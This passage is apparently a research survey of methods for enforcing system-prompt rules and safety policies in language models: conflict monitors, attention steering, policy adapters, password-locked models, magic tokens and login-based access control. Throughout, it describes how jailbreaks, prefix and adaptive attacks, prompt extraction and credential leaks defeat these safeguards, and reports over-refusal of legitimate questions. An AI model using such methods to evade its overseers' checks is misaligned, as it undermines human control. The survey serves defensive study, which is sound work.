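The researchers took conflicts from IHEval, an earlier benchmark, and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt's rule and the user's contradiction. A separate language model then read the written reasoning behind each failed answer and identified the stage where it went wrong. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, so these labels are best treated as a rough guide.

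Models generally failed more in longer conversations, and the causes of failure also changed. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B at first failed mostly at resolution: its reasoning mentioned both instructions, but it followed the wrong one. As the conversation grew, it increasingly failed at identification, because its reasoning no longer mentioned the system prompt's rule. On conflicts about protected information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mainly at the last stage. In one case, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret code, then included the code when describing its instructions.

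In a small experiment, Gemma-4-31B followed the system prompt less often when more conversation separated it from a conflicting user message. The system prompt required answers in English, and the final user message asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one exchange in between, and never with eight. But when the researchers asked the same model only whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it was right almost every time. The rule was still available to the model, which had stopped applying it while doing the user's task.

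### How much weight each instruction gets

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, looked for the cause inside the network. A language model contains many attention heads, small units that gather information from earlier tokens. To help choose the next word, a head gives each earlier token t an attention weight α and adds up the tokens' value vectors v, which are lists of numbers carrying the information:

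o = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_T v_T

Because this is a plain sum, it can be split into the part from the system's instruction and the part from the user's. The researchers measured how much each part raised the score of the word the model was about to produce. These amounts are written φ_system and φ_user. In heads where φ_user is clearly larger, the user's instruction has more direct influence on the answer, even though it ranks lower.

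Their method, V-Steer, changes the balance in those heads without changing the model's weights. It multiplies the value vectors of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. If the system's instruction contributed 1 to a head's output and the user's contributed 3, those contributions become 3.5 and 0.75.

On the formatting conflicts from *Control Illusion*, this raised the share of answers that followed the system's rule from 6.8% to 83.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. With the task repeated in both messages, the share rose from 4.9% to 92.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. When the system prompt told the model that it must always follow the rule, almost the same heads had still favoured the user, which fits the small benefit of such emphasis in the earlier study.

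The experiment is good evidence that the balance of influence affects which instruction the model follows, but weaker evidence that the selected heads cause the problem. When Zeng and colleagues applied the edit to every head, the 8-billion-parameter model followed the system's rule 83.9% of the time, slightly more often than when they edited only the selected heads, though more of its answers broke down into repetition (0.29% against 0.02%).

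### Reminders, monitors and steering

The cheapest repair is to repeat the policy where the model will read it last. The server can add a sentence after the user's message telling the model to return to the system prompt before answering. The user cannot delete it. Lei and colleagues measured what such a reminder does to disguised off-topic questions and to legitimate ones:

| Model | Refuses disguised questions | Accepts questions in scope |
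|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 4.2% → 85.4% | 99.6% → 98.3% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 24.0% → 96.8% | 84.6% → 86.2% |
| GPT-5 | 63.4% → 73.4% | 99.1% → 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.3% → 93.8% | 96.7% → 56.6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 18.2% → 69.3% | 73.7% → 37.1% |

The same sentence had opposite effects on different models. For Llama-3.3, the sensitivity measure d' calculated from these rates rose from about 0.9 to 3.2, so the model became much better at telling the two kinds of question apart. For Flash-Lite, d' rose only from about 1.5 to 1.7. Nearly all of its apparent improvement came from refusing more questions of both kinds, including four in ten of those it was supposed to answer.

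The reminder's effect also varies by language, and in Hindi it cut Mistral 24B's acceptance of legitimate questions from 66.6% to 18.6%. A gentler alternative is to have the model restate the user's question in its shortest form before answering, which removes the disguise. This raised GPT-5's refusal rate for disguised questions to 74.5%, while the model still accepted 98.4% of legitimate ones. With the same method, Flash-Lite refused 70.6% of disguised questions and accepted 81.9% of legitimate ones.

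Models recognise conflicts better than they act on them, and Kariyappa and Suh used that finding to build two monitors, each of which runs the same model a second time. The input monitor checks the conversation for a conflict while the model prepares its answer. If it finds one, the server discards the answer, adds a warning that names the conflict, and starts again. The output monitor waits for the finished draft, checks it against the higher-ranked instructions, and has the model rewrite it if necessary. Only the output monitor can catch a model that reasons correctly and then writes the wrong answer.

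On requests without a conflict, the input monitor added 17% to the median response time and the output monitor added 48%. Against fixed contradictions of formatting rules, the output monitor removed 81% to 99% of failures in Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Results were more mixed on protected information. Claude's monitor often approved refusals that quoted the phrase the model was supposed to keep secret.

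Adaptive attacks were harder to stop. In these, another language model wrote the user's message, checked whether it had worked, and revised it up to eight times. The input monitor cut successful attacks by 45% on GPT-5.3 and 56% on Gemma, while the output monitor cut them by 30% and 49%. Both monitors helped Claude less, and a general reminder about the hierarchy made it more vulnerable.

The input monitor flagged most of the attacks that still succeeded, but the model received the warning and complied anyway. A server that withheld the answer after a warning, instead of asking the same model to try again, would have stopped those attacks, but every false alarm would then leave a legitimate user without an answer.

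V-Steer adds only about 1% to the time per token, but it needs access to the model's internal values, so a deployer who rents a model cannot use it unless the provider offers it. It also requires identifying which words in the prompt conflict. A simpler version boosts the entire system message and weakens the entire user message, but this reduces general ability because the user's message contains the task. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 66.1 to 57.6. A milder setting lowered the score by only 1.9 points and still raised obedience to the system's rule from 6.8% to 60.6%.

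Steering works less well for safety policies than for formatting. On IHEval's safety conflicts, V-Steer raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 15.2 to 39.1 out of 100, while a version of the model trained for the purpose reached 85.5. When the system prompt and user message did not conflict, steering lowered the two safety scores by 8.6 and 7.5 points.

### Training on conflicts

Better training would make the extra machinery less necessary, but a model needs examples that show clearly which instruction should win. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, produce them with a solver, a program that finds the best choice under logical constraints:

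1. A parser breaks the conversation into single instructions and records the rank of each.
2. A language model marks every pair of instructions that contradict each other.
3. The solver picks the set of instructions with the highest total weight, and may never pick both members of a contradictory pair.

The weight of an instruction is B^(K − A), where A is its rank (0 for the system, 1 for the user, 2 for everything else), K is the depth of the hierarchy and B is a large number. With B = 100 and K = 2, a system instruction weighs 10,000, a user instruction 100 and an instruction from a tool 1. A user would need more than a hundred compatible instructions to outweigh one from the system, and a larger B rules out even that. The model still follows lower-ranked instructions that contradict nothing, so it keeps helping with the rest of the request.

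Using the solver to guide a model during a conversation hardly helped on formatting conflicts, raising Qwen3-4B's score from 33.5 to 33.8 out of 100. Yang and colleagues had more success using the solver's decisions to label 43,380 training examples, each with one answer that followed the hierarchy and one that did not. Training the models to prefer the answer that followed it raised Qwen3-4B's score to 47.6 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 13.8 to 41.9.

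The benefit did not extend reliably to security. After the same training, Qwen3-4B's score for resisting attempts to extract its system prompt fell from 25.6 to 20.3, and its score for resisting attempts to take over its task fell from 13.1 to 9.8. Llama improved on both, though only to 17.5 and 30.6. Training the models to imitate the good answers instead raised Qwen's scores to 59.6 and 45.0. But it also lowered Qwen's score by more than 25 points on the same safety tasks without a conflict, and Llama's score for following ordinary rules over several turns fell from 81.6 to 27.4.

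In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report a much better balance with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. They give three reasons why simpler approaches go wrong: a model may break the hierarchy only because it could not follow the instruction in the first place, the right answer to a subtle conflict is often debatable, and a model can score well by refusing too much. They trained GPT-5-Mini on a dataset designed around these problems and generated new attacks against the model as it learned.

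After training, GPT-5-Mini upheld the hierarchy in an average of 94.1% of tests across 16 benchmarks, including attacks written by people, up from 84.1%. It still followed the lower-ranked instruction in about one test in seventeen. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, helpfulness on general safety tests improved, and other abilities declined very little. Guo and colleagues have published the dataset, so developers can also use it to train open models, which did worst against plain contradictions.

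## Putting a safety policy into an adapter

A user can contradict a safety policy written in the system prompt. If the provider puts the policy into an adapter's weights instead, the conversation contains no policy text for the user to contradict. But an adapter, like a prompt, only makes some answers more likely, and a user may find a request for which its effect is too weak to enforce the policy.

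### How Compliance2LoRA builds an adapter

Pathmanathan and Huang designed Compliance2LoRA to serve every policy subset with one trained system instead of 2^n models. They wrote eight policies, on subjects such as harassment, self-harm and privacy, each with an objective and three rules. The system turns them into an adapter in five steps:

1. A frozen embedding model converts each policy text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
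2. The server applies the policy mask, in which a zero hides that policy's embedding from the next step.
3. Attention layers combine the remaining embeddings into one summary vector. They form it at the position of a ninth text, called "Benign", which lets the model answer any request that passes the safety rules.
4. A small neural network, the generator, converts the summary vector into the thin matrices A and B.
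5. The server adds their product BA to the frozen model's weights, and the model answers the user.

The generator produces one pair of matrices for each of seven kinds of weight matrix, and every layer of the model uses the same pairs.

Consider three policies, on misinformation, privacy and sexual content, with embeddings e₁, e₂ and e₃. Attention gives each embedding a weight, and the weights add up to one. Suppose that with all three policies on, the summary vector is

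s = 0.5e₁ + 0.3e₂ + 0.2e₃

The mask [1, 0, 1] switches privacy off. Attention drops e₂ and rescales the other two weights so that they still add up to one:

s = 0.71e₁ + 0.29e₃

These weights are made up, and the real system also gives some weight to the "Benign" text, but the rescaling works the same way. Switching off the privacy policy therefore changes how much the other two policies contribute. The generator also computes the whole adapter from s, so no part of BA represents the privacy policy alone.

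### Training with and without a policy

The generator must learn what each mask should do. For every harmful request in the training set, Pathmanathan and Huang identified the relevant policy and had the model answer under four conditions: with all the policies in its prompt, with all but the relevant one, with only the relevant one, and with none. They then removed the policies from the prompt and trained the system to produce each answer from the matching mask alone. A second stage taught it to prefer one answer over another:

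| Policies active in the mask | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | Written with all policies | Written without the relevant one |
| All but the relevant one | Written without the relevant one | Written with all policies |
| Only the relevant one | Written with that policy | Written with no policy |
| None | Written with no policy | Written with the relevant policy |

The same two answers swap places when the mask changes, so the system cannot succeed by always preferring the more cautious one.

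With eight policies, this scheme uses 18 masks: all on, all off, eight with one policy off and eight with only one on. There are 256 possible masks, so the system has to generalise to the other 238.

### Results with every policy on

Pathmanathan and Huang tested two reasoning models. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged whether each answer was safe.

| Method | Safe answers, 7B model | Safe answers, 1.5B model | Average tokens per query, 7B |
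|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no policies | 80.0% | 70.8% | not reported |
| Policies in the prompt | 93.6% | 87.5% | 2,082 |
| Separately fine-tuned model | 97.0% | 84.5% | 633 |
| Compliance2LoRA | 97.6% | 90.1% | 577 |

On the larger model, putting the policies in the prompt achieved most of the improvement. Compliance2LoRA added four percentage points and used 72% fewer tokens. Its lead over fine-tuning was only 0.6 points, and the researchers give no margin of error. They also don't report how often the model refused harmless requests, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more requests overall.

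### Leakage between policies

Leakage occurs when switching one policy on or off changes how the model applies another. Pathmanathan and Huang tested for this by switching off two of three policies at a time, a combination that was not in the training data. They then used an OpenAI model to count how many of the 7B model's reasoning traces discussed each policy.

| Policies switched off | Traces discussing misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
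|---|---|---|---|
| None | 266 | 172 | 97 |
| Misinformation and privacy | 61 | 81 | 100 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 75 | 183 | 62 |
| Privacy and sexual content | 359 | 79 | 66 |

Switching off any policy reduced the model's reasoning about it, by between 32% and 77%. With the sexual content policy off, about two-thirds as many reasoning traces discussed it as when it was on. Reasoning about the policy left on changed by 6% or less in two of the three tests. In the third, switching off the privacy and sexual content policies raised reasoning about misinformation by 35%.

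The rescaled attention weights might explain part of that rise, since misinformation gets a larger share when other policies are masked. They cannot explain all of it, because on the 1.5B model the same mask reduced the number of traces with reasoning about misinformation from 173 to 138.

With prompting and fine-tuning, too, leaving out some policies affected how often the model discussed the others. When the researchers removed the privacy and sexual content policies from the 7B model's prompt, traces discussing misinformation fell from 226 to 143. A model fine-tuned without the misinformation and privacy policies discussed sexual content in 46 traces, compared with 89 for one trained on all the policies.

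These figures measure what the model discussed, not what it refused. One example in the paper's appendix suggests that leakage can also change whether the model refuses. A user asked for intimate details of a musician's drug addiction. With every policy on, the model refused and cited the self-harm policy. With the misinformation and privacy policies off, the model found no conflict with the self-harm policy, which was still on, and answered. A single example could be chance, but a deployer would need to test for this kind of change before relying on a mask.

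### Why the model still refuses when a policy is off

The base model's own refusals survive when a policy is off, because the generator learned to reproduce whatever the model answered without that policy.

Other policies can also cover the same request. In another example from the appendix, a user asked the model to arrange a meeting for sex while the sexual content and privacy policies were off. The model's reasoning mentioned neither policy, but it went through several others and refused on grounds of harassment and violence.

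After the first training stage, Pathmanathan and Huang tested each request with the policy that covered it switched off. The 7B model still answered 90.9% of requests safely, more than the base model had without any policies. A deployer who switches off the violence policy for a crime-writing tool may therefore get a model that is more cautious than the original. Switching off a policy removes one reason to refuse, but a deployer who needs the model to allow particular content needs a method that trains it to do so.

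### What a user's text can change

The user's message is not an input to the mask or the generator. When the model reads the message, each adapted layer computes

output = (W + BA)x

where x carries information from the conversation. The user's text can change x, but not W, B or A.

But the output depends on x as well as on the weights. Training fitted BA to one collection of harmful requests, so an unusual request may produce an x on which BA has little effect. The model may also reason about the right policy and wrongly conclude that the request complies. In either case, the user gets the forbidden answer without changing the mask the server set. Disguised questions got past the system prompts that Lei and colleagues tested, and nothing in an adapter's design rules out the same failure.

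Pathmanathan and Huang report no test of users trying to undo a policy, in either the main text or the appendix. One of their two test sets, DAN, comes from a study of jailbreak prompts, messages written to defeat refusals. They chose it because its requests have category labels, and they do not say whether they kept the jailbreak text around the requests. The most useful missing experiment would run the same adaptive attacks on each policy twice, first with the policy in the prompt and then with it in the adapter. There is no evidence yet that Compliance2LoRA makes a policy harder to override than a prompt does.

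### Relaxing refusals for approved professionals

Tan and colleagues' PALETTE uses adapters to grant permissions, which a Compliance2LoRA mask does not do. Each adapter relaxes the model's refusals in one field, and the provider loads it on its own servers for professionals it has approved. Tan and colleagues assume that the provider's credential check works, although they describe reliable authorisation as an open problem.

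The full results for Llama 3.1-8B cover expert-level questions in three fields and a general set of harmful requests:

| Field relaxed | Chemistry refusals | Biology refusals | Cybersecurity refusals | General harm refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

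Every adapter worked in its own field but also affected others. The chemistry adapter's effect on biology was 18 points, about twice the biology adapter's effect on chemistry. The cybersecurity adapter had the largest effect on general harms, where refusals fell by 14 points.

The researchers detected refusals by keywords, but they also checked the answers against a key. With only chemistry authorised, the share of biology questions the model answered correctly rose from 5% to 18%, so some leaked answers were useful. An earlier method, CAST, leaked more, with the model answering 39% of the biology questions correctly when chemistry was authorised.

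An approved chemist would get these biology answers just by asking, so the rule is weak but has not been overridden. This still matters for access control, because a provider that approves someone for one field also gives them partial access to neighbouring fields. The provider should either vet them for those fields too or add a separate check on the answers.

Tan and colleagues reduce leakage by also training the adapter on requests from other fields, for which it must leave the model's behaviour unchanged. They choose the borderline requests that an early version of the adapter is most likely to get wrong. The original model refused 98.9% of disinformation requests. After they relaxed refusals of hateful content, the model still refused 85.7% of disinformation requests with the selection step and 63.2% without it.

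The method can also add refusals. For a fictional publisher in the Arab region whose rules exclude subjects such as pork and alcohol, an adapter raised Llama 2-7B's rate of correct refusals from 34.5% to 86.2%. The model still answered all permitted requests.

Tan and colleagues ran AutoDAN, a program that searches for wording that avoids refusals, on the original models as an alternative way to relax them. They did not attack any model with an adapter loaded. AutoDAN lowered refusals of violent requests from 92.8% to 1.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 100% to 92.7% on Llama 3.1-8B. Keyword scoring may exaggerate the effect on Qwen. The comparison still matters for security because an adapter that relaxes one field leaves the base model's own refusals as the only protection in the others, and a user who can defeat those refusals with a text attack does not need the adapter.

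The researchers say that PALETTE should not be a standalone safeguard, and recommend logging, monitoring and continuous attack testing alongside it.

### When merged adapters leak more

PALETTE merges two adapters for a professional who needs access to two fields. For an input x that belongs to neither field, the size of the combined change to a layer's output has an upper limit:

‖(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)x‖ ≤ ‖B₁A₁x‖ + ‖B₂A₂x‖

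If each adapter shifts the output by no more than 0.1, the two together shift it by no more than 0.2. Training encourages small shifts outside an adapter's field but does not guarantee them. The limit also applies to only a single calculation inside the network, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the model's final decision to refuse could still change.

In their tests on Llama 3.1-8B, merging two adapters sometimes caused much more leakage than either did alone:

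| Adapters loaded | Violence refusals | Hate refusals | Illegal activity refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Disinformation | 95.2% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Sexual content | 95.2% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
| Both | 73.5% | 68.9% | 70.4% |

Used separately, the two adapters lowered refusals of hateful requests by 9.4 and 8.5 points. Used together, they lowered them by 31.1 points, well over the sum of the separate effects. One plausible explanation is that refusing is close to a yes-or-no decision, so two shifts that are each too small to change it can do so when combined. Other pairs worked better; with the hate and disinformation adapters merged, the model still refused 95.2% of violent requests.

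Leakage from single adapters is therefore a poor predictor of leakage from a pair, so a provider has to test each combination it offers. Merging adapters removes the need to train 2^n models, but the provider still has to do much of the testing.

### Two lighter attachments

Two designs leave the model's weights unchanged. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that runs beside the model. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a short learned prefix in front of the input. Both designs were built to make a model safer in general, and neither offers a separate switch for each user's policies.

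| | Disentangled Safety Adapters | Policy patches |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider adds | A side network, about 25 million weights for a 7B model | 50 learned vectors, about 0.2 million numbers |
| Extra cost of answering | Under 2% or under 8% more computation, depending on the version | 2.5% |
| Test against override attempts | None, only plain harmful requests | Three classes of attack |

### A network beside the model

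The side network in Krishna and colleagues' design reads the base model's internal values at each layer but never changes them. Both networks give every possible next word a score, and the server blends the two sets of scores:

blended score = λ × base score + (1 − λ) × adapter score

The setting λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the output depends only on the base model, and at 0 it depends only on the adapter. Suppose the next word will begin either a refusal or compliance. The base model scores these two options 0 and 2, while the adapter scores them 3 and 0. The chance of a refusal is then 12% at λ = 1, 62% at λ = 0.5 and 95% at λ = 0. A provider can therefore change λ to make a model refuse more or less often without retraining it.

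Applying the adapter to every request makes the model less useful on ordinary tasks. Krishna and colleagues avoid much of this loss with a second small adapter that classifies each request as safe or unsafe. Safe requests get λ = 1 and unsafe ones get λ = 0. They tested the arrangement on Zephyr-7B, a model with no specific safety training:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Harmfulness score (0 is safest) | Safe answers to 100 harmful requests | Conversation quality |
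|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 15% | 7.07 |
| Ordinary LoRA safety training | 0.04 | 66% | 6.37 |
| Side network and classifier | 0.04 | 74% | 6.89 |
| Copy of the last two layers and classifier | 0.11 | 55% | 7.07 |

The side network matched or beat ordinary safety training, lost less conversation quality, and used less than 2% more computation. The version that copies and retrains the model's last two layers kept all of the original model's conversation quality, but it was less safe and used up to 8% more computation.

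The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from a collection called JailbreakBench, without any jailbreak text. The best version still answered 26 of them unsafely, so the rule was weak even without an attack.

Unlike Compliance2LoRA, this design also lets the user's text affect the safety setting, because λ depends on how the classifier labels the request. If a user disguises a harmful request well enough for the classifier to label it safe, the adapter switches off completely and the base model answers alone. Without the adapter, Zephyr answered only 15% of harmful requests safely. Krishna and colleagues suggest varying λ smoothly with the classifier's confidence, so that a doubtful request would still get some protection, but they leave this to future work. The danger would also be smaller if the base model had its own safety training.

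### Learned prefixes

A policy patch works like a system prompt, but it is made of learned vectors that people can't read. Arif and colleagues place 50 of these vectors before the user's text, each in the position of one token, and train them to make the model answer like a safer model. The patch for Llama 2-7B takes up 4.7 megabytes, while the model takes up about 13 gigabytes.

In a comparison on toxic language, a patch reduced toxicity by 69%, and a LoRA adapter with 200 times as many weights reduced it by 73%. The patch added 2.5% overhead to running the model, and the adapter added 24%. The adapter was presumably kept separate from the model, since adding its update BA to the model's weights W in advance removes nearly all of that overhead.

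Arif and colleagues also tested patches trained to refuse harmful requests, and theirs is the only one of these four projects to report attempts to override its own method. They used 100 forbidden behaviours and three kinds of attack: ready-made jailbreak text, a simplified search for wording that defeats refusals, and a second language model that revised its request after each failure, for up to five queries. Every attack succeeded on overly compliant versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama 3, even with a one-line safety instruction in the prompt. No attack succeeded on any of the three models once the patch was added.

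This is direct evidence that a learned policy can withstand attacks that defeat a written one, but the written policy was a single sentence. Five queries is also a small limit, and the researchers leave open whether the learned policy would withstand stronger adaptive attacks. No successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. More seriously, the researchers don't report how often the model refused harmless requests, and a patch that made it refuse everything would have scored just as well.

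Patches also lost their effect when combined. Llama 2-7B without a patch gave at least one toxic answer in 25 tries to every test prompt, and a patch against toxicity lowered the share of prompts with a toxic answer to 43%. When Arif and colleagues averaged this patch with one against gender bias, the share rose back to 100%. When they averaged in a third patch, for refusing harmful requests, the model answered only 8% of such requests safely, compared with 10% for the unpatched model.

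Training for the three risks one after another worked better for the last one, harmful requests. With a single patch trained this way, the model answered 94% of harmful requests safely, but the share of prompts with a toxic answer rose to 85%. With three stacked patches, each trained with the earlier ones in place, the model answered all harmful requests safely, but the toxic share was 93%. PALETTE's adapters probably merge better because Tan and colleagues train each one to have no effect outside its own field, while Arif and colleagues don't require this of their patches.

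Arif and colleagues intend customers to install patches on their own copies of a model. Anyone who can attach a patch can also detach it, so a patch can restrict the people who use a customer's product but not the customer.

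## Locking features by client: passwords, tokens and merged adapters

A provider that applies different rules to different clients needs a way to identify the client. It can add a signal to the text, such as a password, and train the model to behave differently when the signal is there. Or it can check the client's account on the server and attach different weights. Researchers tried signals in the text first, but someone without permission may guess, find or borrow such a signal.

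### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Their purpose was to study safety testing, not to restrict customers. Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and the researchers needed models with a known hidden ability to find out whether such tests could miss it.

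Fine-tuning trained each model to give a strong answer when the password appeared before and after a question, and to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing.

The hidden ability stays in the weights, and further training brings it back quickly. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good example was often enough to restore most of the performance without the password. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one locked ability could also unlock others, even those behind a different password. A password therefore gives little protection once a customer can fine-tune the model.

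Other researchers have since used the method to restrict paid features to customers who have the password, but Greenblatt and colleagues did not design it to withstand hostile prompts.

### Secret keys and magic tokens

*SudoLM* (2024) describes a key made of ten random tokens. Authorised users put the key before their questions, and the model has learned to use privileged knowledge only when the key is present. Nobody is likely to guess the key, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible keys. But an authorised user can share it, and the provider cannot simply issue a new one because training has tied the key to the model's weights. Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) point out in *sudoLLM* that once a key leaks, the provider has to discard the fine-tuned model.

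Keeping the key on the server makes it harder to pass on. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) switch a model between three modes using random eight-character strings of letters and digits, which they call magic tokens. They had Qwen3-8B write three answers to each of about 11,000 English prompts: a lawful and constructive one, an unfiltered one and a refusal. They then fine-tuned the same model on all the answers, with a different string in the system prompt for each kind. In use, the server inserts the string and end users never see it. If a moderation system flags a request, for example, the server could switch the model to refusal.

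The table shows what the model produced in each mode, averaged over five English test sets:

| Mode | Constructive and safe | Refusal | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 95.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Refusal | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered | 31.8% | 0.4% | 67.8% |

The unfiltered mode exists so that a company's own staff can generate attacks for testing. However, an ordinary user needs only a single string to unlock it, and the unlocked model gives unsafe answers to most of the test prompts.

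Si and colleagues tested the model with and without the right string, scoring it from 0 to 100, with full marks for a safe and constructive answer, half marks for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. This version of the model also read an open label that selected American or Chinese safety rules. On English tests it scored 97.5 with the constructive string, 94.0 with no system prompt and 90.8 with a random string. On English jailbreak prompts alone, the scores were 94.3, 87.4 and 83.4. A wrong guess therefore makes the model somewhat less safe but does not switch it to the unfiltered mode. The original Qwen3-8B averaged 78.3, so the model kept much of the benefit of its training even without a valid string.

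Random strings are a weak test, because a serious attacker would try to learn the real string, which is in the system prompt. The models that Yang and colleagues tested were poor at keeping system prompts secret. The study also doesn't establish whether the unfiltered string would work if a user typed it into an ordinary message.

A provider can avoid the problem by not creating an unfiltered mode in a model that serves the public. Si and colleagues also trained a model on the constructive answers, then trained it to prefer them to the other two kinds. This model had no unfiltered mode to switch on, and its English score of 97.6 matched that of the switchable model, but it required a second stage of training.

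### Marking each question with the user's rights

Saha and colleagues' sudoLLM gives the model information about the user without giving the user a key. It works in three steps:

1. The server checks the user's login.
2. A small language model rewrites the question in slightly different vocabulary, depending on whether the user has permission.
3. The main model, which has learned to recognise the two vocabularies, answers authorised users and refuses restricted subjects to everyone else.

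The two vocabularies share the 500 most common words. The researchers randomly split most of the remaining tokens into two halves, one for each group of users. While the small model rewrites a question, the server subtracts 10 from the score of every token in the other group's half, which cuts that token's odds by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The differences are hard for a person to notice. In one question about magnetism, the authorised version called a property "essential" and the other called it "necessary".

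Saha and colleagues demonstrated the method on medical and legal questions because fine-tuning the commercial models on dangerous material would have broken their terms of service. The models were supposed to refuse unauthorised users on both subjects. On LegalBench, a set of legal questions not used in training, GPT-4o refused 46.8% of unauthorised questions with instructions alone, 36.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 100% with sudoLLM. But with sudoLLM it answered 84.8% of authorised users' questions on that set, instead of all of them.

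The researchers then tried prefix attacks, which make a forbidden answer look as if it has already begun. These exploit the fact that a refusal depends heavily on a model's first few words. The table gives attack success rates for the shortest and longest prefixes:

| Model and prefix | Instructions only | Ordinary fine-tuning | sudoLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 5 words | 6.6% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
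| GPT-4o, 100 words | 21.0% | 12.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 5 words | 59.7% | 67.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 words | 91.9% | 82.7% | 23.3% |

The paper's main claim, a 13-fold improvement, comes from the first row and is the smallest improvement over instructions that GPT-4o showed at any prefix length. The smaller model gained much less, and between 23% and 44% of attacks on it still worked. All of these attacks used questions from the two collections that also supplied the training data, and every version refused those questions more reliably than any others. These results don't cover role play, machine-optimised text or other classes of attack.

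The hidden vocabulary appears to cause the improvement. When the researchers repeated the attack on GPT-4o with questions in the authorised vocabulary, the success rate rose from 0.4% to 93.3%.

An attacker who learns how the vocabulary is divided could write in the authorised half. The server rewrites every question, so it should replace the forged wording. It can also run a detector that estimates which vocabulary a question came from and rejects a mismatch. In a test of this attack, GPT-4o's refusal rate on medical exam questions fell from 100% to 80.2% without the detector and to 91.0% with it. With the detector, the model refused at least 96.8% of questions on each of the other five test sets. Knowing the scheme therefore gives an attacker some help, although Saha and colleagues describe the threat as neutralised.

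The bigger advantage over a secret key is that the provider can respond to a leak by cancelling the stolen login or requiring a second proof of identity, without retraining anything. Until the provider notices the theft, the thief gets everything the account allows, and the sudoLLM paper acknowledges that its method adds no protection in that case.

Other designs that make the model itself apply permissions have the same limit. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write out an authorisation check before it answers or acts. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers a model according to the user's permission level, and explicitly assumes that attackers cannot steal credentials or impersonate anyone.

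### How Locket attaches its locks

Locket, by He and colleagues, locks features with adapters instead of a signal in the text. The provider trains one adapter for each feature it sells, which makes the model refuse requests for that feature. When a client logs in, the server looks up which features the client has paid for, merges the adapters for all the others and attaches the result to the frozen model. If a client has bought mathematics but not database queries or summaries, the server merges the adapters for those last two. If the client later buys summaries, the server leaves out the summaries adapter.

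Attaching the adapters, which happens once per session, took about one second on the researchers' hardware and did not slow down the answers. Each adapter has 120 to 130 million weights, less than 2% of the model's size.

He et al. list resistance to credential sharing among Locket's advantages, because clients have no password to extract from the model or pass on. But the server still has to identify the client, which they assume the provider's login system does. Anyone who borrows a client's account therefore gets its features too. As with sudoLLM, the advantage over a password in the prompt is that the provider can cancel the account without replacing the model.

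### Training against the worst internal change

An adapter trained only on ordinary requests could easily fail on an unusual one. He et al. try to prevent this with latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations during training instead of its input text.

For each question about a locked feature, the training data contain a fixed refusal and the correct answer. Before each update, a program searches for the small change to the network's internal values that would most push the model to give the correct answer. It applies the change at the input and at four of the layers, and refines it over 16 steps. Training then adjusts the adapter so that the model refuses even with this change. Training also penalises the adapter for altering the model's answers in general conversation.

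The reasoning is that any text attack must work by shifting these internal values, so a model that refuses under the most damaging shift the program can find should also refuse under the shifts an attacker can cause by choosing words. This is not guaranteed, because the program searches only for shifts below a set size and may miss the worst one, and unusual text may cause larger shifts.

### Merging the locks

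Adapters trained this hard to refuse interfere with one another. When He and colleagues simply added several together, the model apologised in response to every request, including requests for features the client was allowed to use. They solved this by limiting the strength of the sum.

They measure strength by the spectral norm, written ‖ΔW‖, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any input. Here ΔW is the correction that an adapter makes to one layer's weights. The server applies the rule at each layer:

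ΔW = ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + …

limit = τ × the largest norm of any single adapter

If ‖ΔW‖ is above the limit, multiply ΔW by limit ÷ ‖ΔW‖

The setting τ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that τ is 0.8 and that two adapters have norms of 1.0 and 0.8 at some layer. The limit is then 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8. The norm of their sum can be as high as 1.8, depending on how far the two corrections point the same way. If it is 1.5, which is above the limit, the server multiplies the sum by 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.53, and the merged adapter has a norm of 0.8.

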